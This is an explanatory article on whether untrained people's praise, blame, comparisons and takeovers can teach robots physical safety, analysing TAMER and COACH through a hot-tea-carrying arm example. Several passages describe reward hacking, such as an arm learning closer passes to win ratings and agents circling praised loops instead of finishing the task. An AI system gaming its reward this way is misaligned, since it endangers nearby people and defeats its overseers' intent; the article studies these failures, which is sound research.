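# What non-expert feedback can and cannot teach robots about physical safety

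## Robots, physical harm and the people who rate them

A robot that works near people can learn from their reactions how to move. Someone watches it and presses a button for good or bad, picks the better of two recorded attempts, stops it, or temporarily takes control. Software converts these reactions into numbers, and the robot changes its behaviour to increase those numbers. Much of the appeal is that the people need no training in robotics. It is less clear whether they can teach a robot not to hurt anyone. A dangerous movement often does no damage, so a person who judges by the outcome may reward it.

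### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the parts of this process with a household robot. The *state* is the situation in the home, which the robot observes only through its cameras and other sensors. An *action* can be as small as a command to one joint motor or as large as putting a cup on a shelf. The *reward* is a number that scores an action in its state, and the *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it senses. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at a task.

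The robot's learning aims at the *return*, which adds up the rewards of a rollout and shrinks the later ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The best policy, in the standard definition that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also gives, is the one with the highest expected return.

A home robot arm carrying hot tea past a seated person could follow a slow path or a fast one. The slow path takes 8 seconds and stays at least 30 cm from the person. The fast path takes 5 seconds. It turns towards the person at 1.5 seconds and is closest at 3.0 seconds, when it is 2 cm away. Both paths deliver the tea without touching anyone.

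Suppose the designers reward only delivery, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95 per second. The slow path is then worth 0.95⁸, about 0.66, and the fast path 0.95⁵, about 0.77. The robot learns the fast path without any malfunction, because the reward has no term for the person in the chair.

The designers could add one by hand, but then they would need another for spills and another for the cat, and they would have to decide how much each matters relative to a cold cup of tea. Metz and colleagues note that for many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Designers usually get round this by collecting human judgements and fitting a *reward model* to them, which is a learned function that predicts the rating a person would give. The reward model can then score the many attempts that nobody watches.

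### Feedback, and the people who give it

The simplest judgement is *evaluative feedback*, praise or blame for behaviour just seen. It may be a score from 1 to 10, as in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), or a press on one of two buttons marked plus and minus. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the two buttons are popular because non-experts can use them easily. The well-known algorithms TAMER and COACH learn from signals of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists safety evaluation as a use of such feedback separate from teaching the task.

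In a *preference comparison*, the person sees two rollouts and chooses the better one. Researchers like comparisons because they assume people find it easier to rank two things than to score one on an absolute scale. But according to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people's labels get noisy when the two movements look alike, and a pass at 2 cm may look much like one at 6 cm.

A person gives a *stop signal* to halt the robot when they judge it dangerous to go on. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a version where a supervisor blocks catastrophic actions during training and the blocked cases train a classifier, which then blocks similar actions without the supervisor. In a *takeover*, the person temporarily takes control, and the robot later learns from the episode. Both carry information about timing that a score at the end lacks. If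 someone gives the fast path a thumbs-down after the tea has arrived, the software still has to work out that the trouble began with the turn at 1.5 seconds, a problem called *credit assignment*.

A *lay rater* is a person without training in robotics or safety engineering who gives a robot feedback. "Lay" refers only to that training. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) asked care providers to teach a robot assistive tasks by demonstration over several visits to a home, without live advice from a robotics expert. A care provider can be a lay teacher of robots and still know far more than any roboticist about passing a hot drink to a frail person.

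Developers want feedback from non-experts partly because only they have some of the information a robot needs. A robot can arrive with general skills, but it has to learn on site where a household keeps its cups and how close its members let a machine come. Most of those members could not write a formal specification of good behaviour, but they can say which of two movements is better.

Lay raters can have advantages over experts besides costing less. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), which grew out of a symposium of researchers, records their impression that newcomers forgive a robot's errors less readily than robot researchers do, and that researchers forgive them less readily than the "wranglers" who look after robots all day. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. The same participants described robots that ran into visitors after a good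 record of avoiding the development team. A later review attributed that record partly to the developers, who had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

### Collisions, near-misses and safe success

For a robot that drives through a crowd, any contact with a person is a collision. Contact is harder to judge for a robot arm, which has to touch things to be useful. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 97 simulated manipulation tasks, therefore judges contact by which things touch. For example, the gripper must touch the object it carries, but that object must not touch a fragile one nearby. *SafeStage* ignores contacts that are weaker than 0.1 newtons or shorter than a few frames of the simulation.

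*Contact force* measures how hard the touch was. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a ceiling of 200 newtons for its simulated arms, a figure taken from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people. It also grades severity, because a simple pass or fail would treat a contact of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 as the same event. With hot tea, a spill is a greater worry than force. The benchmark also flags any held object that tilts more than 15 degrees in transit, as a cautious stand-in for a spill. Fan and colleagues note that passing their checks does not certify physical safety, and their scenes contain no people.

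*Clearance* is the smallest distance between the robot, or what it carries, and a person or obstacle. *Time-to-collision* also accounts for speed. It is the time until contact if both keep their current motion. A cup that is 20 cm from a shoulder and approaching it at 40 cm per second has a time-to-collision of half a second. The inverse, here 2 per second, serves as a threat score because it rises as contact gets closer.

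A *near-miss* is an event that caused no harm but would have if position, timing or luck had been slightly different. The fast path is a near-miss because the person would have been harmed if they had leaned forward for a biscuit at the wrong moment. Sensors cannot directly record harm that did not happen, so clearance and time-to-collision have to serve as proxies. Researchers do not always treat these as safety measures. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports collisions under navigation but lists minimum distance and time-to-collision as "social" measures, along with courtesy and smoothness. It computes the social measures only for trips that reached the goal.

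*Safe success* means finishing the task with no collision, damage or breach of a safety limit on the way. Luo and colleagues split the ordinary success rate into two parts:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

In one benchmark scene, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. The robot moves the can and the bottle falls, but an ordinary goal check still records a success. Counting only violations is the opposite error, because a robot that never attempts the task can never break a rule. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another benchmark, puts such cases in a separate category called "vacuous" safety.

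Current systems often complete tasks unsafely. Fan and colleagues tested fifteen policies that succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks and found 18–28% of their rollouts unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful rollouts broke at least one safety rule, depending on the policy.

Whether a path counts as a safe success depends on which limits someone has written down. If the only rule is "no collision", both tea paths are safe successes, but if the rules also require a minimum clearance of 10 cm, the fast path fails.

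### Measured, certified and felt safety

In *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a lecture at the Swedish university KTH, Linard distinguishes three meanings of "safe". A manufacturer that adds a sensor to prevent collisions is following good practice, which is *normative* safety. *Objective* safety is whether accidents then become rarer, which can be measured by counting them with and without the sensor. *Perceived* safety is whether people trust the system.

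Compliance with a standard belongs under the normative heading. The standard for industrial robot cells is ISO 10218-2, now in its second edition (ISO, 2025). The tea-carrying arm would fall under ISO 13482, which covers service robots and addresses the conditions for physical contact with people. In mid-2026, ISO had a final draft in the approval phase to replace the 2014 edition. A certificate shows that the maker met the standard's requirements, but it doesn't show what will happen in a particular living room.

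Perceived safety can change while the robot's settings stay the same. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, put 61 people through a mock medical evacuation, some as bystanders and some as casualties the robot carried. Each person went through every operating mode twice and rated how safe it felt. The casualties felt less safe the second time, although the speeds were the same.

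Measurements can also miss differences in safety. Pandey and colleagues use an index for a robot that drives about a room. It runs from 0 (danger) to 1 (safe) and is based on distance and stopping distance, with an exponent that adjusts it to the individual. With their example setting of 46 cm as the minimum allowable distance, both tea paths score 0 at their closest points, so the index does not distinguish 30 cm from 2 cm.

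### Two experiments

In simulation, a policy can succeed almost every time and still be unsafe. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a goal past two pillars. The policy's inputs included the hand and the goal but not the pillars, so it could learn about the pillars only through the reward. The pillars were not solid, so the hand could pass through one, with a small penalty for each step inside, and continue to the goal. The success rate therefore stays near 1 even when a policy collides in 80% of episodes.

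That gap is partly an artefact, since a real pillar would have stopped the arm. The clearance figures matter more for the tea. Hao compared a reward that penalised only collisions with one that also penalised closeness. The extra term is ((8 − d)/8)², where d is the clearance in centimetres. It rises from 0 at 8 cm from the surface to 1 at contact, so it would be zero on the slow tea path and peak at 0.56 on the fast one. Hao then tested both policies on pillars thicker than those in training.

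| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Safe success, 3.0 cm radius (as in training) | 3.5 cm radius | 5.5 cm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closeness penalty | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 69.3% | 9.5% |
| With closeness penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

On the familiar pillars, the difference in safe success between the policies is not statistically significant. That measure hides how close one policy came to the pillars. It cleared them by a centimetre, and making them half a centimetre larger was enough to ruin its performance. Keeping a greater distance made the path about 19% longer.

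Hao also tried multiplying the collision penalty by 25 and by 50, without the closeness term. Only one or two training runs in ten kept safe success at 50% or better on the thickest pillars. This is one simulated task with a fixed layout, and a still larger penalty might do better. But if the pattern carries over to human teachers, harsh marks for accidents will not be enough, and someone will also have to mark down close passes that ended without a collision.

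In the second experiment, which used simulated people, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025, *MobileH2R*) trained a wheeled robot to take objects from a person's hand by imitating a motion planner's demonstrations. The planner looked ahead, avoiding both where the person was and where they were about to be. When Wang and colleagues removed the look-ahead, success fell by 4.0 percentage points on average, while contact with the person rose by nearly half, from 10.9% to 16.1%.

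Their definition of success already counted any contact with the person as a failure, so contact did lower the success rate, but so did dropped objects and timeouts. A team that watched only the success rate would have seen a modest dip without knowing whether the robot was dropping cups or bumping into people.

Wang and colleagues also had the planner end the arm's motion in front of the person, partly because an arm reaching around from behind can feel unsafe even if it never touches them. Contact rose to 19.8% without that rule, so at least in this case, the motion that feels safer was also safer.

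### The question

Can lay raters teach the arm to take the slow path?

One answer is that non-experts can judge physical safety. People have a lifetime's practice at judging when something is about to hit them, and the person in the chair has every reason to care how close the robot comes. If that person can compare the two paths, or hold a stop button, the 2 cm pass will get a bad rating. Some raters will miss it, but their mistakes are noise that more raters and better questions will average out.

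The rival view is that lay feedback rewards the success people can see. Both cups arrive, but one arrives three seconds sooner. A rater who misses how close the robot passed, or forgives it because nothing happened, will prefer the faster path. If most raters err this way, adding more of them will only reinforce the error, and a robot optimizing for high ratings may learn to pass even closer (a case of *reward hacking*). Raters make mistakes on either view, and the dispute is over whether those mistakes are random or biased in one direction.

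## How TAMER and COACH turn praise and blame into behaviour

When a rater notices the 2 cm pass and presses the minus button, software must work out which movements the press refers to (the credit assignment problem) and how much to change each one. The best-known methods for this are TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017), which learn from the presses alone, without a reward function from a designer. With either method, a rater who rightly objects to the fast path can still fail to teach the robot to avoid it.

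### TAMER learns to predict the rater

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) wanted non-programmers to be able to train a machine by watching it and pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Their method, Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (TAMER), learns a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), for action a in state s.

Feedback arrives late because people need time to see, judge and press a button. When a robot takes one action every few seconds, the delay hardly matters, because the press is clearly about the latest action. A robot arm takes many actions a second, so TAMER spreads each press over several of them. The designer picks a probability distribution for the delay between an action and a person's reaction to it. TAMER then gives each recent action a share of the press, called its *credit*. The credits add up to 1, and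 each equals the probability that the person was reacting to that action.

Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. When Knox, Stone and Breazeal later put TAMER on a physical robot, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely (*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*). Suppose the tea-carrying arm uses the same setting and makes ten decisions a second. The cup passes the person's shoulder at 3.0 seconds, and the rater presses minus at 3.5. The six actions between 2.7 and 3.3 seconds each get a sixth of the blame, and the turn towards the person, at 1.5 seconds, gets none.

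The next step is regression. In the 2009 version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the state and the action. When a press of value h arrives, the software averages the features of the recent actions, using their credits cᵢ, and compares the model's prediction with the press:

error = h − w · Σ cᵢfᵢ

w ← w + (step size) × error × Σ cᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ stands for the features of action i and w for the weights. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The robot therefore learns nothing from a near-miss that the trainer gives no feedback on.

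Finally, the robot takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback in its present state:

a = the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER does not add up later rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of the blame at 3.0 seconds back to the turn that led there, but TAMER does not. After the rater's press, the arm may well turn towards the person again and try a different movement only when the cup is already at their shoulder.

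The choice of features can help. If one feature measures closeness to the person, this press lowers its weight, and the model will predict worse feedback for any action that brings the cup that close. But the press would not change the weight of a feature for speed of approach if the cup leaves as fast as it came. The cup comes nearer until 3.0 seconds and then moves away, so half of the blame falls on the retreat and cancels the half that falls on the approach.

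### What TAMER asks of the rater

Knox and Stone deliberately left future rewards out of TAMER's calculations. They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a button, so each press is a full judgment of recent behaviour. The software therefore doesn't need to trace a distant outcome back to its cause.

This makes teaching physical safety depend almost entirely on the rater. To teach the slow path, the rater has to see at 1.5 seconds where the turn is heading, take into account a scald that probably won't happen, and give feedback before the credit window has passed. Knox and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of this design that the trainer has to communicate the right behaviour in each situation and cannot just mark good and bad outcomes.

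People don't always work that way. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, so that the system could learn from images, and had nine people train it to play an Atari bowling game. The training loss for each pair of action and press is

loss = credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The software stores every button press and trains on it repeatedly, because a 15-minute session yields only about a thousand presses. After seven minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did.

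But the trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that had decided the result. Warnell and colleagues had allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds. When they instead tried a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which puts only about 1% of the credit on anything more than 2 seconds old, the agents learned less well.

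In bowling, waiting for the pins to fall does no harm, because knocking them down is the goal. Waiting for the tea to arrive would not distinguish the two trips, because both cups arrive. A longer window doesn't solve the timing problem either. With a 4-second window, a press at 3.5 seconds reaches the turn, but it puts equal blame on everything else the arm has done since it set off, including a second and a half of good movement towards the table.

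### COACH compares the robot with its own habits

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, started from a different idea of what a press means. In their experiment with a virtual dog, people's feedback for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

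A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose in that state. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what this robot usually does there.

At 1.5 seconds the arm can turn towards the person or carry straight on. Suppose a careful rater values the slow path at 10 and the fast one, with its risk of a scald, at 4. Their ideal feedback depends on the arm's habits:

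| How often the arm turns | V | Advantage of turning | Advantage of going straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 |
| 50% | 7.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| 10% | 9.4 | −5.4 | +0.6 |

As the arm settles into the slow path, the praise fades, so the rater doesn't have to keep praising it for every cup of tea. The first row is more awkward, because an arm that nearly always passes close should get only mild blame for doing so. It has to learn mostly from praise on the rare occasions when it goes straight on, and it can't get that praise if it never does so.

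COACH, which stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, has no model of the rater. Each press changes the policy directly. If π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the update is

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback and α the step size. The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise moves the parameters that way and blame moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π makes up for the fact that common actions collect more feedback than rare ones.

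To cope with lateness, COACH uses a *delay* d and an *eligibility trace* e, which is a fading record of recent actions. At every step, the software does two things:

e ← λe + ∇π / π, for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The decay λ sets how fast the record fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set the delay to 6 steps (about 0.2 seconds) and the decay for ordinary praise and blame to 0.95, which halves an action's weight roughly every 0.45 seconds.

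Suppose the tea arm has the same step length and decay as the TurtleBot, but a delay setting of half a second. Blame from a press at 3.5 seconds then starts at the closest point, at 3.0 seconds, and works backwards, so the arm gets no blame for retreating. The turn came 1.5 seconds before the closest point, or about 45 steps, so it gets 0.95⁴⁵, or about a tenth, of the blame that falls on the pass. With the TurtleBot's delay setting, the turn's weight would be about 0.06.

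The trainer of the TurtleBot also had a stronger button, worth +4, with a decay of 0.9999, so that one press could reinforce a long sequence of actions. There was no equivalent button for blame. If the rater presses minus at 3.5 seconds and then, pleased to have the tea, presses +4 half a second after it arrives, the turn receives about +3.96 for the delivery and −0.10 for the near-miss. This imbalance is specific to one experiment's settings, and a long-range minus button would be easy to add, but someone would have to think of adding it.

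Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. Deep COACH stores short stretches of experience, each ending when the trainer presses a feedback button, and learns from them repeatedly. It also keeps the policy's action choices close to random, so that a few presses visibly change what the agent does and the trainer does not give up, though a few misplaced presses can presumably change it too.

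In one task, an agent in the video game Minecraft had to walk around the edge of a room. After learning this, it sometimes cut through the middle again because a small batch of replayed experience had briefly made its policy worse. It usually recovered after a few more updates, but with Deep TAMER some of these lapses were permanent. For a robot carrying hot tea, even a brief relapse would matter, and it could come long after the rater had stopped watching closely.

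### What convergence guarantees

COACH is called "convergent" because its policy can converge to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. This happens if the feedback, on average, equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that does not depend on the action. Advantage feedback meets this condition because V(s) does not depend on the action. Strictly, the rater would need to know the robot's policy to work out the advantage, but in practice they estimate it by watching the robot.

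The guarantee is relative to what the rater values. A rater who forgives the near-miss and values the fast path at 10 and the slow one at 7 can meet the condition as well as the careful rater can. COACH will then converge on the fast path.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a poor policy when people give either of two other kinds of feedback, because it leaves out the discount factor. A trainer might report the immediate reward of each action, or press 1 when the robot does what the trainer would have done and 0 otherwise.

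Shah and colleagues give the example of a robot that can go left, for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right, for 10 immediately. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left whatever γ is. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and lets the trace accumulate without decay. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, provided the trainer is consistent.

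For the tea, this flaw in COACH is fairly harmless. Without discounting, a cup after 5 seconds is worth the same as a cup after 8, so a reward for delivery alone no longer favours the fast path. E-COACH makes a more useful change by having no decay, so every action since the start, including the turn, gets the same weight as the pass. Over many attempts, the harmless actions will also appear in attempts that the rater likes, so their blame averages out. But this takes many attempts, and each one on the fast path is another near-miss with hot tea.

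### What people have taught with them

Knox and Stone's original study is still the best evidence that lay people can train a machine this way. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, a standard problem called Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines. No earlier method had been shown to learn that fast, although other methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or marginally better.

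Both tasks have a visible score, and Knox and Stone told the trainers to maximise it. Someone training a robot arm to carry tea has no on-screen score for danger.

The teachers of physical robots have been researchers. Knox taught a robot called Nexi five ways of moving relative to an object on the floor. One was to approach the object and stop about two feet away, the distance people keep in conversation. This took 9.5 minutes of active training. It is close to a lesson in clearance, so praise and blame can teach a robot to keep its distance. But the only information Nexi's model had about the world was the object's distance and direction. Hao's simulated arm could not have learned to keep its distance this way, because it had no input for the pillars it was supposed to avoid. A lay rater has no obvious way to tell whether a robot has an input for the object it should avoid.

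The robot's information about the situation can also differ from what the rater sees. This mismatch caused most of Knox's failed sessions. For example, when the object left the range of the tracking cameras, Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position while Knox judged the robot by the real one, so Knox and colleagues added an alarm. They also found that the robot took a moment to start moving visibly after it had chosen a new action, so feedback could be applied to the wrong action.

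To avoid collisions, Knox had a separate button on the remote control that made Nexi stay still and switched off its learning. The robot therefore could not learn from the moments when a collision seemed likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, with a co-author as trainer. In one, the robot approached a pink ball when far from it and backed off when near. For the most ambitious behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole sequence with a +4. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer had to build up from parts.

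TAMER can also lose behaviour it has already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a test to show why. They first gave the robot many quick presses for staying still near the ball, which added up to a large reward. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they praised it once, it immediately drove forward. TAMER treats each press as a measurement of how good an action is, so a single +1 lowered the high value it had learned for staying still. A rater who has taught a TAMER robot the slow path with many presses could likewise weaken that behaviour later with a single one. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

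| Study | What people taught | Who taught it | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Tetris, Mountain Car | 9 and 19 people, some with no technical background | Lines cleared, time to goal |
| Knox and colleagues | Five movements of a physical robot | The first author | Training time |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | Five movements of a physical robot | A co-author | Whether the robot learned them |
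| Warnell and colleagues | Atari bowling | 9 people, backgrounds not described | Game score |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Walking to a goal and around a room in Minecraft | Two of the authors | Task reward, position in the room |

These studies show that people can get a machine to do what they want within minutes. They did not test whether lay people would use that ability to teach a robot caution, and none of them reported contacts, near-misses or clearance.

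### Getting the blame to the turn

A rater who understands the delay can work around it. With TAMER's window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, any press between 1.7 and 2.3 seconds applies to the turn. With COACH and a half-second delay setting, the best time to press is 2.0 seconds. The rater then has to object a second before the cup reaches its closest point.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) reports that trainers sometimes give feedback for actions that have not happened yet. Knox and colleagues planned to use this by having Nexi signal its intentions, so that a person could punish a harmful action before the robot carried it out. This is attractive for physical safety because, with ordinary evaluative feedback, a person can punish a near-miss only after it has happened.

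Another remedy is to slow the lesson down. Arumugam and colleagues ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react. If the arm practised at a fifth of its normal speed, a trainer's half-second delay would cover only a tenth of a second of its normal motion. But an arm that approaches slowly may not look dangerous.

The rater could also set up the turn on its own, with an empty chair, and press minus each time the arm swings towards it. Or they could mostly praise the slow path, where every action is fine and it matters less which one gets the credit. But all of these tricks require some idea of how the software assigns credit, and Knox and Stone told their trainers nothing about the learning algorithm. The manufacturer of a home robot would have to explain how credit is assigned or design an interface that people can use without knowing.

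Fine-tuning the window may not help much. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compared windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds for human feedback in a navigation task. Success rates were 69%, 71% and 76%, but results varied so much between evaluations that the order means little.

A more promising approach is to ask people how late they were. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied takeovers in simulated driving. The delay came partly from reaction time and partly because the human supervisor sometimes saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. A robot that learns from late rescues may learn how to avoid hitting a tree but not how to stay on the path.

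Experiments with a simulated humanoid and an artificial supervisor whose lateness could be controlled confirmed the effect. With equal amounts of data, policies trained on late interventions failed about three times as often as those trained on early ones.

Zhu and colleagues tried blaming all 30 steps before a takeover equally, but this worked poorly. They suspect such a window contains good actions as well as bad ones, which is also the problem with Deep TAMER's long window on the tea path. In their own method, the supervisor grades each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale. The lowest grade means the car had made a minor mistake, and the highest means it had crashed or could not recover. The software then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that provoked a takeover must have been worse than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first. From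 many such comparisons, the software learns a penalty for each action.

On a simulated highway, 34% of the resulting policy's runs ended in a crash or off the road, against 85% for a standard method that learns only from the takeovers. On a roundabout the figures were 24% and 36%, and at an intersection 40% and 45%. When the software used a preset guess at how late the supervisor took over, instead of the supervisor's answers, the highway figure rose to 58%.

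Another method in the comparison counted driving as good if it was far in time from any human takeover. Its cars were the fastest on the highway, but every run ended in a crash or off the road. Silence has no effect in TAMER and COACH, but a system that treats silence as approval would learn that passing close is acceptable each time a near-miss drew no feedback.

The supervisors in these experiments were experts, and nobody has shown that lay raters can judge how late their own feedback came. But the judgment is easy. Someone who pressed minus at 3.5 seconds could probably say that the trouble had started well before then.

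### TAMER and COACH in current robot learning

Recent work uses the ideas behind TAMER and COACH more than the original algorithms. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the reward, and COACH as one that guides the policy update directly. Current systems with a reward model usually plan ahead to maximise the predicted reward, whereas TAMER considers only the next action.

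*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on a system called GUIDE, which learns a reward model from live scores. People's standards drift during a session, so a score of 0.6 may mean something different after ten minutes. Pref-GUIDE deals with this drift by converting the scores into preference comparisons between moments close together in time. But if the arm takes the fast path now and the slow path several minutes later, the system won't compare the two directly.

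*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) replaces button presses with error-related potentials, brain signals that occur when a person notices a mistake, recorded from 12 people. The task is unusually relevant to the tea example because a simulated arm has to pick up and place objects on a cluttered table while keeping a safe distance from other objects. The premise is that people typically prefer a path with some clearance even if it is longer. If the raters share that preference and notice when the arm passes too close, their feedback will favour keeping a safe distance.

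Research on robot hands and arms is moving towards richer feedback. In *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, Welte and Rayyes (2025) point out that people can give evaluative feedback without being skilled at the task, as long as they can judge it, but that this feedback gives the robot little guidance on what to do instead, so it has to find out by exploring. In their overview, the systems built on diffusion models, a recent and popular type of policy, all learn from corrections, in which a person shows the robot a better movement. If a rater takes hold of the tea arm at 1.5 seconds and steers it straight on, the software has much less to infer about what the arm should have done.

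## How untrained people give feedback, and what that does to a safety lesson

Software that learns from button presses has to assume what each press means. TAMER treats a press as a complete judgment of an action, while COACH treats it as a judgment of whether the action was better or worse than what the robot usually does. People who have never trained a robot may mean something else. They press plus to encourage the robot or to hint at what it should do next, and they stop giving feedback for reasons the software cannot detect. Misreading their feedback matters when the robot is learning to keep hot tea away from someone's shoulder, though it may not matter much when the robot is learning to bake a cake.

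### More praise than blame

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send it any reward from −1 to 1 at any time by dragging a mouse. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot could do the task, so its progress does not explain the pattern. The participants were not all novices, as their self-rated experience with machine learning averaged 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 7.

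*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found the same habit in data from two TAMER studies, in which 27 people taught Tetris and 19 taught Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward than negative even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

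Some of Sophie's trainers said they believed the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also feel bad about punishing a robot, or may stop because it does not visibly react. Having the robot undo its latest action after negative feedback would address the last problem. For a tea arm, backing away from the person would also be the right response to that feedback.

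The study provides little evidence on whether negative feedback from lay people is enough to prevent disasters, because the software penalized disasters automatically. If Sophie put the eggs in the oven, the software ended the attempt and gave a reward of −1.

### Why a praised robot may never finish

Excess praise does little harm in TAMER, which only compares the actions available at the moment. It causes problems when the software adds up future rewards, which Knox and Stone call the *positive circuits* problem.

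A robot that can return to where it was can repeat the same loop forever. If praise outweighs blame along the loop, every lap earns more reward. With an average reward of r per step and a discount factor of γ, endless circling is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

At 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for never reaching the goal is 50. Reaching the goal ends the reward, so the trainer would have to give more than 50 for the final step to make finishing worthwhile. If each button press is worth +1, that takes more than fifty presses in quick succession. With a discount factor of 1, the total is infinite, and no number of presses is enough.

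People can create such loops without noticing. Suppose a rater presses plus whenever the tea arm moves towards the table and does nothing when it drifts back. The arm then gets a plus each time it repeats the cycle, although the rater meant each press only as a comment on one movement. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this distinction by having people train a virtual animal. In both experiments, their feedback fitted comments on actions better than rewards for the learner to maximise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion.

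To see how common the loops are, Knox and Stone had a new agent maximise each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' reward models. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. Those trainers had been teaching an agent that ignored future reward, so they had no reason to avoid loops. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using agents with various discount factors. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with more praise than blame. Even among trainers who mostly gave blame, half created such a loop.

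Praise given at a steady rate also changes which path the tea arm chooses. At 0.5 per second, with the earlier discount factor of 0.95 per second, the praise is worth about 2.3 on the fast path, 3.4 on the slow one, and 10 if the arm hovers forever with the cup. A rater who praises everything would therefore steer the arm away from the near-miss, but because the slow path lasts longer, not because it is safer.

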